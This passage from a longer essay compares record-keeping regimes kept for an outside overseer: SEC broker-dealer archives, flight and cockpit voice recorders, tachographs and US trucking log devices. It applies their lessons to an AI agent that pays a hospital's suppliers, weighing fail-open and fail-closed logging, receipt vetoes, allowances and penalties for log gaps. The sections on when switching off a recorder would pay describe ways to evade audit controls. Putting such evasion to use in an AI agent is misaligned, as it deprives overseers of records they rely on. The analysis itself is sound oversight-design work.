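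Securities regulators in the United States have longer experience with this. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve records of their business. A firm that kept these records electronically used to need a third party with access to them. The SEC explains that this third party filed a written undertaking to promptly give regulators whatever they needed to download the records. Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*, a summary from an accounting firm, describes the third party's job as providing the records if the firm did not or could not.

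Many firms disliked the arrangement. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they worried that giving an outsider this access put their data and cybersecurity at risk. The SEC amended the rule on 12 October 2022. The *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments Chart* from FINRA, the industry's own supervisory body, gives the compliance date as 3 May 2023. A firm may now replace the third party with one of its executive officers, who must have access to the records and be able to provide them. The officer may appoint up to three specialists to help. The amended text in the Federal Register (2022) also addresses the destruction of records by requiring either an audit trail or storage that nobody can overwrite, along with a backup or redundant system.

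The officer is a weaker guarantee for a second principal than the third party. The third party could open the archive even if the firm's managers refused, but the officer is one of those managers. In exchange, the regulator gets a named person it can hold responsible. That may work well at a large bank, where the officer has a career to lose. It is less reassuring at a firm that is collapsing or whose managers are hiding something together. Firms can still choose a third party, and an outside company that prepares or maintains a firm's records must file its own undertaking with the SEC.

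### When a payment waits for a receipt

A simpler design would have the recorder hold back each payment until the hospital's computer returned a signed receipt for the entry. The hospital would then have a record of every payment that went through the recorder, but it could also stop any payment by not sending the receipt. It would not have to give a reason, and it could even stop payments by accident. If its server failed on a Friday evening, suppliers might go unpaid until Monday. Requiring a receipt would therefore give the hospital the power to block payments, and the vendor agreed to a log because it would not accept that power.

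If the payment doesn't have to wait for the hospital to acknowledge the record, the vendor keeps control, but the hospital can't be certain of receiving the record. The vendor's machine can crash, or somebody can unplug it, between the payment and the arrival of the copy, though that interval may last only a fraction of a second. If the payment does have to wait, the hospital can hold it up by staying silent. A system is fail-closed if the activity stops when recording breaks down, and fail-open if it continues. No protocol removes the choice between them.

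A designer can, however, make the veto less selective. Suppose the recorder sends only a fingerprint of each entry before the payment, and the full entry an hour later. It mixes a random number into the fingerprint so that the hospital can't work out the payee and the sum by testing guesses. The hospital then can't tell whether it is acknowledging a payment to Birch Linen or a routine check of a file, so it can't block only the payments it dislikes. It can still stop the agent completely by refusing every receipt, but it has good reason not to, because its own suppliers would go unpaid.

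The parties can also have somebody with no stake in the payments issue the receipt. The custodian in Emirdag's draft has little reason to refuse one, but it can still go offline. The draft avoids a veto by recording each action after the agent has completed it. If the custodian assigns the sequence numbers, though, the operator cannot finish the next record until the custodian has answered for the last one, which the draft calls a "synchronous dependency". The agent could keep working while its records queued up. But the 300-second limit, read literally, would require the custodian to reject any record that an outage delayed for longer, and later records in the same chain would then fail too. The draft has no procedure for this, so an operator would have to leave a gap, put a false capture time on the records, or stop the agent.

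Writing the entry in two parts reduces what an outage can hide. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) separates records of permission, made before an action, from records of what the agent did, including cases where something stopped it. The hospital's recorder could likewise write "about to pay Birch Linen $4,800" before the payment and the result afterwards, sending both without waiting for a reply. If the machine crashes in between, the hospital may have the first entry without the second, and would then know which payment to ask the bank about.

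A limited allowance goes further. The recorder lets the agent run, say, 50 entries ahead of the hospital's receipts and then stops it. The vendor could then destroy at most 50 entries that the hospital had not acknowledged. At 40,000 entries a month, the agent would use up the allowance in about 54 minutes, so the hospital would have to withhold receipts for that long to stop it. With an allowance of five entries, the vendor could destroy at most five, but the hospital could stop the agent in about five minutes. The parties can negotiate the number, but a smaller allowance protects the hospital more at the vendor's expense. For payments, it would make more sense to set the allowance in dollars, because 50 small invoices matter less than one large one.

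### What happens when a recorder breaks

Regulators of aircraft and trucks have faced the same choice, because recorders break and grounding a vehicle costs money. Most of their rules let a vehicle with a broken recorder keep operating for a limited time.

The US rule in eCFR's *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders* lets a pilot finish the planned flight if a recorder fails after take-off. The operator may also fly the aircraft to a place that can repair it. An operator without an airline or commercial certificate may fly for up to 15 days with the recorder broken or removed, but it must enter the date of the failure in the maintenance records and put up a notice where the pilot can see it. It can have 15 more days if a pilot or a qualified mechanic certifies that the repair needs them. The aviation regulator introduced the 15 days in *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*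 (1992) to keep these operators from being "forced out of service unnecessarily".

Airlines get less time, three days under a limit the regulator decided on in November 1991. In 1990 the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents and needs the recording after a crash, had asked for a stricter deadline than the one then in force. It suggested that an airline might have to end a flight at the next destination where repairs were possible, which was closer to a fail-closed rule than the regulator would accept.

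European truck operators must repair a broken tachograph as soon as circumstances permit. If the truck cannot get back to base within a week, an approved workshop has to do the repair on the way. Meanwhile, the driver writes down his hours by hand and signs them. If nobody makes the repair in time, the authorities can ban the vehicle from use where national law allows it.

The US rule for logging devices is similar, according to J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026). The driver must notify the company in writing within 24 hours, reconstruct the current day and the previous seven on paper unless those records are still available, and continue on paper until the device works. The company has eight days to fix it, and the driver may not use paper for longer than that (J. J. Keller, 2024). But if the company files a proper request for more time within five days of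 the driver's notice, it counts as compliant until the regulator decides, so a slow decision lengthens the gap.

Computers can be stricter and stop running when they cannot keep a log. Windows has a security setting that shuts the machine down immediately if it cannot log security events, and after the restart only an administrator can log on until somebody resets the setting. The Linux audit service lets an administrator choose what happens when the disk is full, from ignoring the problem to halting the machine. Halting suits owners who care more about keeping a complete record than about avoiding lost work. It also lets anyone who can fill the log shut down the machine, including an intruder with no right to the record.

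| Recorder | How long the activity may continue | What must happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorder, operator without an airline or commercial certificate | 15 days, then up to 15 more | Entry in the maintenance records and a notice to the pilot |
| European tachograph | Until repair is possible; on the way if the truck cannot return within a week | Handwritten, signed record of hours |
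| US logging device | 8 days, or longer with an extension | Notice within 24 hours and paper logs |
| Computer set to halt | No time | Nothing, since the machine is off |

The truck rules require a substitute record but the aircraft rule does not, presumably because nobody can write down by hand what a flight recorder measures. The substitute is weaker than the original because the driver writes it himself and can falsify it. It still commits him to an account of his hours that an inspector can check against fuel receipts or toll records.

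These deadlines would be too long for an AI agent. In eight days a driver completes perhaps eight shifts, while the hospital's agent would make more than 10,000 entries. The hospital could instead limit what the agent may do without a working recorder. For example, the agent might pay only existing suppliers, up to $5,000 in all, while the vendor's staff keep a list by hand.

### Punishing the gap

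Time-limited operation is tolerable partly because an undeclared gap is itself an offence, so an inspector can act on a missing record without proving that the driver exceeded his hours. European inspectors can ask a driver at any time for his records of the current day and the previous 56 days. If they reasonably suspect fraud, they can send the truck to a workshop for tests, and may keep any manipulation device as evidence. National law must provide penalties that are "effective, proportionate, dissuasive and non-discriminatory", and the company is generally liable for what its drivers do.

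The SEC has used the same principle on a larger scale. In December 2021 it fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million because employees had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not preserved the messages. In September 2022 it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for similar failures. Failing to keep the required records was itself the violation, so the SEC did not have to show that any message concealed a fraud.

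The messaging cases also show how long such a gap can last. By the SEC's account, employees at the 16 firms, including supervisors and senior executives, routinely did business on their own phones from January 2018 to September 2021. Rule 17a-4 was in force throughout, and its outside party could hand over the archive. But the messages had never entered the archive, so the outside party could not provide them, and no missing sequence number showed that they had been left out. Punishment for a gap deters only if somebody can find the gap by other means.

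The charge for a gap in the log also has to exceed the expected penalty for whatever the gap hides. Suppose a recorded payment would cost the vendor $400,000 if the hospital noticed it, and the chance of that is one half. The vendor can then expect to lose $200,000 by leaving the payment in the log. If the contract charges $20,000 for a gap, it is cheaper to switch off the recorder. The hospital doesn't know what a gap hides, so it would have to set the charge for the worst plausible case, which would be harsh on a vendor whose disk had simply failed.

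Transport regulators reduce this unfairness by treating declared and undeclared gaps differently, and the hospital could do the same. If the vendor reports a failure within an hour, keeps a list by hand and repairs the recorder within a day, it pays nothing. If it reports nothing, the contract treats any disputed payment from that period as the vendor's fault unless the vendor can show otherwise, much as some courts may presume against a party that does not disclose its evidence. The vendor's liability then rises with the harm done during the gap, but only for payments the hospital finds out about.

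The contract must also cover gaps the hospital causes. To avoid a bill, the hospital could refuse copies for a day and then blame the vendor for the missing entries. The vendor can protect itself by anchoring its entries with a timestamping authority whenever the hospital stops answering.

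## What do flight recorders achieve?

Flight recorders are probably the best-known records kept for a second principal. The airline owns the recorder, the pilots are recorded, and after an accident a government investigator takes the recorder and reads it. An airline may not fly without one, except for the few days that the rules allow for repairs.

### What the recorders store

An airliner carries two recorders built to survive a crash. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and other cockpit sounds. Engine noise, warnings and clicks help investigators work out how fast an engine was turning or when a system failed, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the Federal Aviation Administration,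 the US aviation regulator.

The United States began requiring data recorders on larger airliners in the late 1950s. ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency, lists a US amendment of 26 June 1964 on installing voice recorders in large airliners, and the FAA dates their introduction to 1966. The first voice recorders kept 30 minutes of sound.

Many airliners also have a quick access recorder, which stores flight data that the airline can easily download. US rules do not require one, and it does not have to survive a crash.

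| Recorder | What it stores | How much it keeps | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Measurements from instruments and controls | At least 25 hours | Investigators, after an accident |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls and other sounds | 2 hours, or 25 on newer aircraft | Investigators, after an accident |
| Quick access recorder | Similar measurements, sometimes more of them | Depends on the model | The airline, after ordinary flights |

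The voice recorder writes over its oldest sound whenever the aircraft has power. After an uneventful flight, the recording is gone within hours of the aircraft's next use, so nobody hears most of what pilots say. Overwriting protects their privacy better than any rule about access could, but investigators have also lost a good deal of evidence to it.

### Who takes the recorder after an accident

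Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international standards for accident investigation. Under it, an investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, and expressly not to apportion blame or liability. According to ICAO workshop slides, the investigating authority should also be separate from the civil aviation authority. This separation is useful because the regulator may be partly at fault.

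In the United States, the NTSB is the investigator and takes the recorder to its own laboratory. The FAA can get the data through the NTSB, and takes the recorder only when it investigates without the NTSB. The recorder goes back to its owner afterwards. Annex 13 also requires investigators to read the recorders without delay, according to the trade publication AIN (*Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13*, 2023).

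Flight recorders use sealed access. An accident triggers it, and the investigator can then open the record without the airline's agreement. But the airline has custody until the investigator arrives, and somebody has to report the event first. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and flew over them before climbing away. The NTSB heard about it 46 hours later, and by then the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. The investigators still found several serious safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of how the crew had made its decisions.

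### From a recording to a design rule

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 took off from New York and flew into turbulence behind a larger jet. Its tail fin tore off, and 260 people on board and five on the ground died. A weak fin, a bomb or a violent manoeuvre could each have explained the wreckage. Many people suspected a bomb, because the 11 September attacks had happened only two months earlier.

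The flight data recorder showed that the pilot flying had swung the rudder, the hinged part of the fin that pilots control with pedals, hard from side to side several times within a few seconds. Engineers calculated from the data that the sideways force on the fin was well above what the design rules required a fin to withstand. The fin had therefore met the standard, which did not require designers to allow for repeated full reversals of the rudder.

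The NTSB then recommended that the FAA revise the standard to include limits on rudder pedal sensitivity. On 22 November 2022, 21 years after the crash, the FAA published a rule requiring designers to make airliners strong enough to withstand rapid pedal reversals, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. Investigators got the explanation from the recorder fairly quickly, but the NTSB, like the inspectors general, can only recommend changes, not order them.

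### The lost recording of Alaska 1282

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737, at about 14,830 feet. The crew landed safely at Portland, Oregon, and the cockpit voice recorder kept running on the ground. The airline's manual required crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, if possible, as soon as the aircraft was secure, but nobody did. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said a maintenance team went out to do it "right at about the two-hour mark", as Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) reports. By then the recorder had written over the whole flight.

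The other recorders still had their data, and NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how investigators used it. The plug had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held it down, yet it had stayed in place for about 150 flights. Engineers estimated the load on the plug from the aircraft's vertical movements, using quick access recorder data that covered the last nine flights. At one point the plug's effective weight had fallen from 63 pounds to about 25, which helped explain how a loose plug could creep upwards until it came free.

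Without the voice recording, the NTSB could not determine whether noise was the only reason the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to hear each other over the interphone. It therefore did not know whether to recommend new equipment, a new procedure or more training.

The most important missing record was the removal record that Boeing's workers should have written when they opened the plug at the factory. It would have prompted an inspection when they closed the plug. None of the workers said they knew who had opened it. A flight recorder could not have filled this gap, because the mistake happened before the aircraft flew.

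The airline had custody of the voice recorder for the two hours in which the recording could have been saved, and the recording was lost because nobody pulled the circuit breaker. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone at the airline wanted to lose it, but a second principal cannot easily tell whether someone forgot to pull the breaker or chose not to.

Such losses are common. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that suffered from overwritten voice recordings. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway. These often cause no damage, so the crew may fly on.

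As early as 2002, the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines add pulling the circuit breaker to their checklists, but the FAA only advised them to do so. After the Alaska accident, the NTSB again asked for a requirement. In July 2026, the FAA issued a safety alert recommending that operators confirm their manuals include the instruction (FAA, 2026). Alaska's manual already included it on the day of the accident. The airline has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers share the responsibility with pilots, and the NTSB thinks this would probably have saved the recording had it been in place then.

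### Twenty-five hours

A longer recording loop reduces the need for anyone to remember to save the recording before it is overwritten. Europe requires 25-hour voice recorders on large aircraft built since the start of 2021. The NTSB asked for the same in the United States in *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018). The FAA did not issue its final rule until February 2026, after Congress required them in a 2024 law.

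FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of August 2026, sets out the current deadlines. Airline aircraft built on or after 16 May 2025 must have a 25-hour recorder, and so must other large passenger types with 30 or more seats. For most other aircraft required to carry a voice recorder, the requirement applies to those built from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight. The FAA's rule does not cover aircraft already in service, which the NTSB regards as its main weakness, but the 2024 law requires airlines to refit their existing fleets by 16 May 2030. Until then, an aircraft like the one at Portland may still fly with a recorder that keeps only the last two hours.

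The cost of new equipment does not easily explain the delay. The FAA found that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes hardly any more. Replacing recorders already in use costs more, roughly $25,000 each, or about $580 million for the 23,273 aircraft the FAA counts in the existing fleet.

A 25-hour recorder will not preserve every recording. Word of the San Francisco incident took 46 hours to reach the NTSB, and a busy aircraft could well have power for more than 25 of those hours.

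### Recorders that stop or disappear

A flight recorder provides no evidence of what happens after it stops. When SilkAir Flight 185 crashed in Indonesia in 1997, both recorders had stopped before the final dive, the voice recorder several minutes before the data recorder. Indonesian investigators said they could not determine the cause, while the NTSB believed the evidence pointed to a deliberate act by a pilot. The circuit breaker used to preserve a recording after landing can also stop the recorder in flight, and investigators cannot use the missing minutes to learn who, if anyone, pulled it. The latest voice recorders have a battery that keeps them running when the aircraft's electrical system fails.

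Investigators may also be unable to reach the recorder. Searchers took almost two years to recover the recorders of Air France Flight 447 from the Atlantic. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014, and nobody had found the aircraft nearly ten years later (Claims Journal, 2024). In both cases the only full copy of the record was on board.

ICAO's standards now require large airliners of types submitted for certification since 2021 to have a way to make recorder data available promptly. Manufacturers can comply by fitting a recorder that ejects and floats, or by transmitting the data. Most airliners in service are older types, so investigators generally still need to find the recorder.

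### Why pilots accept the microphone

ICAO acknowledges that pilots may see the voice recorder as an invasion of privacy that other professions do not face. In return, Annex 13, as reproduced by the aviation safety site SKYbrary, bars the investigating state from releasing voice recordings or transcripts for purposes other than the investigation. A designated authority can allow release if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

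ICAO says in its manual on protecting investigation records that the information may stop being available if people can use the records for purposes other than investigation. A pilot who expects to hear his own words in court has a reason to say less in the cockpit or to the next investigator.

In the United States, the FAA may not use a voice recording to fine a pilot or to suspend or revoke a pilot's licence. European law protects the data recorder as well as the voice recorder, according to a summary titled *Regulation 996/2010 on the investigation and prevention of accidents and incidents*. In Britain, *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) make it a contravention for an investigator, who is the second principal here, or anyone who received the record from an investigator, to knowingly break the European restrictions.

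But the protection is incomplete. Once the FAA returns a recorder to the airline, it has no authority over what the airline does with the recording, so a pilot's employer may face fewer federal limits than the government does, though union contracts may add others. The bar on fines and licence penalties also does not prevent criminal prosecution. The Independent Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that some countries use voice recordings to prosecute pilots despite Annex 13. *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, also criticizes the annex for not clearly covering recordings from phones and other cameras in the cockpit.

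Pilots raised many of these worries when the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders. A longer recording captures earlier flights unrelated to the accident, and some commenters expected crews to censor themselves. That could be dangerous, because two pilots catch each other's mistakes largely by talking. The FAA replied that nobody had reported the FAA misusing a recording. This answers only part of the objection, since several commenters were worried about employers and prosecutors.

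### Reading the data after ordinary flights

Airlines also learn from flights on which nothing went wrong. In a practice called flight data monitoring, an airline downloads the data after ordinary flights, and software compares each flight with set limits, such as a maximum speed at 500 feet above the runway. A small team examines the flights that exceeded a limit. If many crews arrive too fast at one airport, the cause may be the approach procedure there, and the airline can change its training or ask air traffic control for a different descent.

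ICAO's standards require operators of larger airliners to have a flight data analysis programme, but in the United States these programmes are voluntary. The data have protections similar to those for voice recordings. Programmes commonly remove the pilots' names or limit who can see them, and the FAA generally does not use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

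The main difference is that the airline, the first principal, reads the data on its own employees within days, so detection is far faster than with a sealed recorder. But the investigator learns nothing from the monitoring programme unless the airline shares its findings, so a second principal that relied on monitoring alone would have to trust the airline's account.

### The evidence that recorders improve safety

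The evidence for both kinds of reading is mostly examples such as Flight 587. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s as recorders spread, but more reliable engines, better simulators and systems that warn pilots of high ground spread over the same period, so the link between recorders and fewer accidents is only a correlation. A controlled comparison is hardly possible, because nearly every airliner carries recorders.

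Flight data monitoring is a little easier to evaluate. An airline can count its fast approaches before and after it changes its training. A fall would show that crews are flying closer to the procedure, but not that the airline had prevented an accident, because accidents at any one airline are too rare for the same comparison. Comparing airlines with and without a programme is also difficult, because well-run airlines are more likely to start one.

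The FAA faced the same difficulty with its 25-hour rule and did not estimate how many accidents it would prevent. L3Harris, which makes recorders, claimed that refitting the existing fleet would bring benefits of $31 million a year, but the FAA would not adopt such a figure because it could not predict future accidents or credit later improvements to the recordings alone. It calculated instead that the rule would justify its total cost of $69.7 million if it prevented five deaths in 20 years, with each valued at $13.7 million. This calculation somewhat favours the rule, because it discounts future spending by 7 per cent a year but does not discount the deaths. If the deaths were discounted in the same way and all fell in the tenth year, the rule would have to prevent about ten, which is still few compared with the number a single airliner crash can kill.

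These benefits come from learning. An investigator finds out what happened, and a manufacturer, airline or regulator changes something in response. Aviation provides little evidence on whether recorders also make pilots more careful, because its rules deliberately restrict punishment. Regulators can accept that restriction partly because pilots are on board and already have a very strong reason to avoid a crash. The hospital's vendor has no such reason to avoid paying a bill twice with the hospital's money. A contract that copied aviation's limits on punishment would encourage the vendor's staff to be frank about mistakes, but it would need an exception for deliberate acts and a way for the hospital to get its money back.

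## What did recording truck drivers' hours change?

Trucking offers better evidence about deterrence than aviation, because inspectors use records of drivers' hours to fine them and take them off the road. The EU and the United States limit driving hours because tired drivers are more likely to crash, but a driver who earns by the mile loses money by stopping. For decades, American drivers wrote their hours in paper logbooks, where they could easily hide violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Some drivers said they had to break the limits to keep to their dispatchers' schedules.

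The trucking company, or carrier, is the first principal here, and the safety regulator is the second. The record covers the driver directly and the carrier indirectly.

### The European tachograph

EU law requires a tachograph in most heavy trucks. Drivers may normally spend up to nine hours a day at the wheel, with no more than four and a half hours of driving between breaks (*Discovering and Explaining Driver Behaviour under HoS Regulations*, 2023).

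In a digital tachograph, a sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals about the truck's movement to a unit in the cab. The unit stores speed, distance and the driver's activity, along with faults, power cuts and attempts at interference. Newer models also store the truck's position at certain points, such as border crossings. The unit records driving automatically when the wheels turn, but the driver chooses between "other work" and "rest" by hand. If he unloads cargo with the tachograph set to "rest", the record will be wrong and nothing in it will show the mistake.

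National authorities issue four kinds of card, which give their holders different powers.

| Card | Holder | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One driver, who may have only one | Identifies him and keeps a copy of his activities |
| Company card | The carrier | Downloads the carrier's data and locks it against other carriers |
| Workshop card | An approved workshop | Activates, tests and calibrates the tachograph |
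| Control card | An enforcement authority | Reads, prints and downloads the data at a check |

None of these cards lets its holder rewrite past driving time. The driver also carries one copy of his hours on his card, and the truck holds another. An officer at the roadside can put a control card into the tachograph, download both copies and compare them. Software can do much of the analysis. The 2023 paper describes a method that takes a driver's tachograph log, labels each activity, and identifies infractions and their causes.

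Newer "smart" tachographs, which new trucks have had since June 2019, can also send some data by short-range radio to an officer's equipment as the truck drives past. The data mostly concern signs of tampering, such as a power cut, a sensor fault or driving without a valid card. The latest version also shows whether the driver has exceeded the maximum driving time. The EU's tachograph regulation forbids automatic fines based on this signal, so the officer still has to stop the truck and read the full record. The officer must delete the data within three hours unless they point to manipulation or misuse.

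The regulator can therefore see a few warning signs live and must request everything else. The hospital and its vendor could copy this arrangement. The hospital would see at once if the recorder lost power or skipped an entry, but would have to ask before reading about any particular payment.

### The American logging device

US rules let a truck driver drive for up to 11 hours within a working period of up to 14 hours, then require at least 10 hours off duty. In 2012 Congress required electronic logging devices to enforce these limits, and the regulator, FMCSA, completed the detailed rule in 2015. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017. During a roadside check, the driver transmits the log to the inspector.

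Some trucks have no logging device. The rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015), exempts drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30. It also exempts trucks with engines from before 2000.

The main difference from Europe is that American vendors certify their own recorders. In Europe, a tachograph manufacturer needs official approval for each model, with separate certificates for its function, its security and its ability to work with other makers' equipment. American vendors have been able to self-certify since February 2016, as Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* describes. A vendor declares under penalty of perjury that its product meets the federal specification, and FMCSA adds the product to a public list. The carrier picks a device from the list and pays for it, so a vendor could win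 customers by making cheating easy. Until late 2025, FMCSA did little to check a product before listing it.

### Four million inspections

The US requirement gave researchers a comparison group, which aviation lacks. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before the 2017 deadline, so it changed little for them, but most small carriers had waited. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, compared the two groups before and after the deadline. According to a University of Arkansas summary, they used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018, with eight large carriers as the control group.

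Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the large carriers from the change at the small ones:

effect = (small after − small before) − (large after − large before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harsh winter. The method is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the devices.

Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer violations of the hours rules after the deadline, but they still broke the rules more often than the large carriers. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier article on the same research, Scott, Balthrop and Miller describe the fall in stages. Before the deadline, inspectors found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The rate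 dropped to 8.0 per cent while the regulator enforced the requirement lightly, and to 6.0 per cent after 1 April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device increased.

The second drop suggests that enforcement mattered as well as recording. But some drivers probably installed a device only when the penalties rose, so the figures cannot separate the two effects. The rate then levelled off at 5 to 6 per cent. The researchers think it stayed there because inspections are rare, and a driver who expects nobody to read his log can still profit from breaking the rules.

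These rates count only the violations that inspectors found. Many violations did not show up in paper logs, so the rate before the deadline was probably understated and the true improvement may have been larger. But inspectors would have counted a convincingly falsified electronic log as compliance, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Evidence from outside the inspections suggests that drivers did change how much they drove. Carriers used to drive more when freight prices were high, and a study described in the University of Arkansas' *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* suggests that the devices limited how much more they could drive. Livestock haulers also objected strongly to the devices, although the limits on their hours had not changed. The Congressional Research Service infers from such complaints that some operators may have been routinely breaking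 the limits.

### Making up time on the road

Single-truck carriers also had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, frequent lane changes, following too closely and hard braking. Scott and his co-authors explain this as "offense displacement", an idea from criminology in which misconduct shifts from what a record covers to what it does not. The logging device records hours for the inspector, and drivers appear to have made up for lost hours by driving faster.

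A driver paid by the mile has an incentive to drive faster when the device limits his hours. If he used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours, he averaged 60 miles an hour. To earn the same in 11 hours, he has to average about 65. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott said that drivers had to try to work faster because the requirement had reduced their productivity.

The earlier article gives the raw changes between roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018.

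| Change in weekly average | Owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | About the same rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The 43.4 per cent rise in unsafe driving and the 43 per cent fall in hours violations are separate results, and their similar size is a coincidence. The 43.4 per cent rise is a raw figure, while the published estimate, which accounts for the change at the large carriers, is 26 per cent.

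The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on violations. 2018 was a busy year for freight, and more trucks on the road would mean more crashes with or without logging devices. Scott and colleagues allowed for this with an index of total freight and registration data on the number of carriers, but the index would not show whether small carriers had taken a larger share of the work. They claim only that crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen.

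Whether trading long hours for higher speeds made the roads more dangerous depends on how much each contributes to crashes. The University of Arkansas summary describes the link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes as fairly limited, and the link with unsafe driving as much stronger. But *Large trucks*, a research page from the insurers' road safety institute IIHS, cites a study of large truck crashes in which drivers with hours or logbook violations were more likely to have triggered the crash. Fatigue is hard to measure because investigators have no equivalent of a blood-alcohol test for it. One estimate attributes up to 20 per cent of truck and bus crashes to fatigue, but a National Academies panel concluded that the available information could not support a reliable figure.

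This kind of displacement also depends on the pressures that remain after recording begins. Drivers often wait unpaid at warehouses while their trucks are loaded or unloaded, which uses up their working period. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that this waiting costs an average driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year, and says it encourages speeding. Large carriers can avoid some of the delay by leaving a trailer with the customer and driving off with another, but small carriers often cannot afford spare trailers. Scott, Balthrop and Miller therefore suggest more flexible hours rules, which would reduce the pressure without removing the record.

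Recording more than hours could also help. European tachographs already store speed, so a driver who sped to make up time would leave evidence of it. The regulator would still have to check the speeds as well as the hours.

### The forecast of 1,844 crashes

In 2015 the US Department of Transportation estimated that electronic logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. National totals vary too much from year to year to test that estimate. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports 5,340 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2024, down from 5,478 in 2023 and 5,959 in 2022. The 26 deaths are about 0.5% of the 2024 total, and the drop from 2023 to 2024 was more than five times as large.

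The comparison between small and large carriers is a better test, and it does not support the forecast. The benefit the department predicted was so small that it could be hard to detect even there. But the requirement changed small carriers' behaviour most, so they should have shown most of the improvement if the forecast was right.

Elking (2022) used the same kind of before-and-after comparison to study deaths. He found that the requirement did not reduce deaths and may have increased the overall fatality rate. His results and those of Scott and colleagues are not entirely independent, because both rely on the same deadline. If something else changed for small carriers around that time, it could have biased both results.

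### Carriers that chose the devices

A study from before the deadline had reached a much more favourable result. Researchers under contract to FMCSA collected records from 11 carriers, covering 224,034 truck-years, 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. Trucks with electronic logs had 11.7 per cent fewer crashes overall and 5.1 per cent fewer preventable crashes than trucks without them. Their rate of driving-related hours violations was 53 per cent lower. The researchers adjusted for the year, the carrier, other safety equipment on the truck, and whether it ran long or regional routes.

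The two studies agree about hours but disagree about crashes, partly because different kinds of companies had the devices. Carriers that bought them before the deadline did so voluntarily. The 11 carriers were mostly large, with managers who could read the logs, warn a driver who was close to the limit and change the next day's schedule. An owner-operator who bought a device in December 2017 because the law required it had no such manager and was still paid by the mile. Recording hours might therefore prevent crashes at a large carrier but lead an owner-operator to speed.

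Trucks with devices may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed, such as better routes or lighter traffic, which could account for part of the result. The study found a larger difference for all crashes than for preventable ones, which are those the driver could reasonably have avoided. If the devices worked by keeping tired drivers off the road, preventable crashes should have shown the larger difference.

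The studies also counted different crashes. The earlier study used carriers' own records, which included minor collisions, and its sample was too small to show a clear difference in the more serious crashes that carriers must report to the government. Scott and colleagues counted only those reportable crashes. Both results could therefore be correct, but the later study is the better guide to what happens when a regulator requires recording of a party that does not want it.

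### When the vendor holds the record

Early on 16 December 2022, a truck ran into a party bus in Virginia at 65 miles an hour and killed three passengers. The truck's electronic log listed its driver as within his permitted hours and sharing the driving with a colleague. The NTSB found that the colleague had lost his job eight days before the crash and had never been in the truck. The driver had worked about 75 hours in the week before the crash. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* reports that office staff at the carrier, Triton Logistics, had invented co-drivers to hide excess hours. After the crash, the carrier changed the supposed colleague's details before sending the record to FMCSA.

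FMCSA fined Triton $36,170, roughly the cost of the truck. The agency removed the logging device from its list in January 2025, just over two years after the crash.

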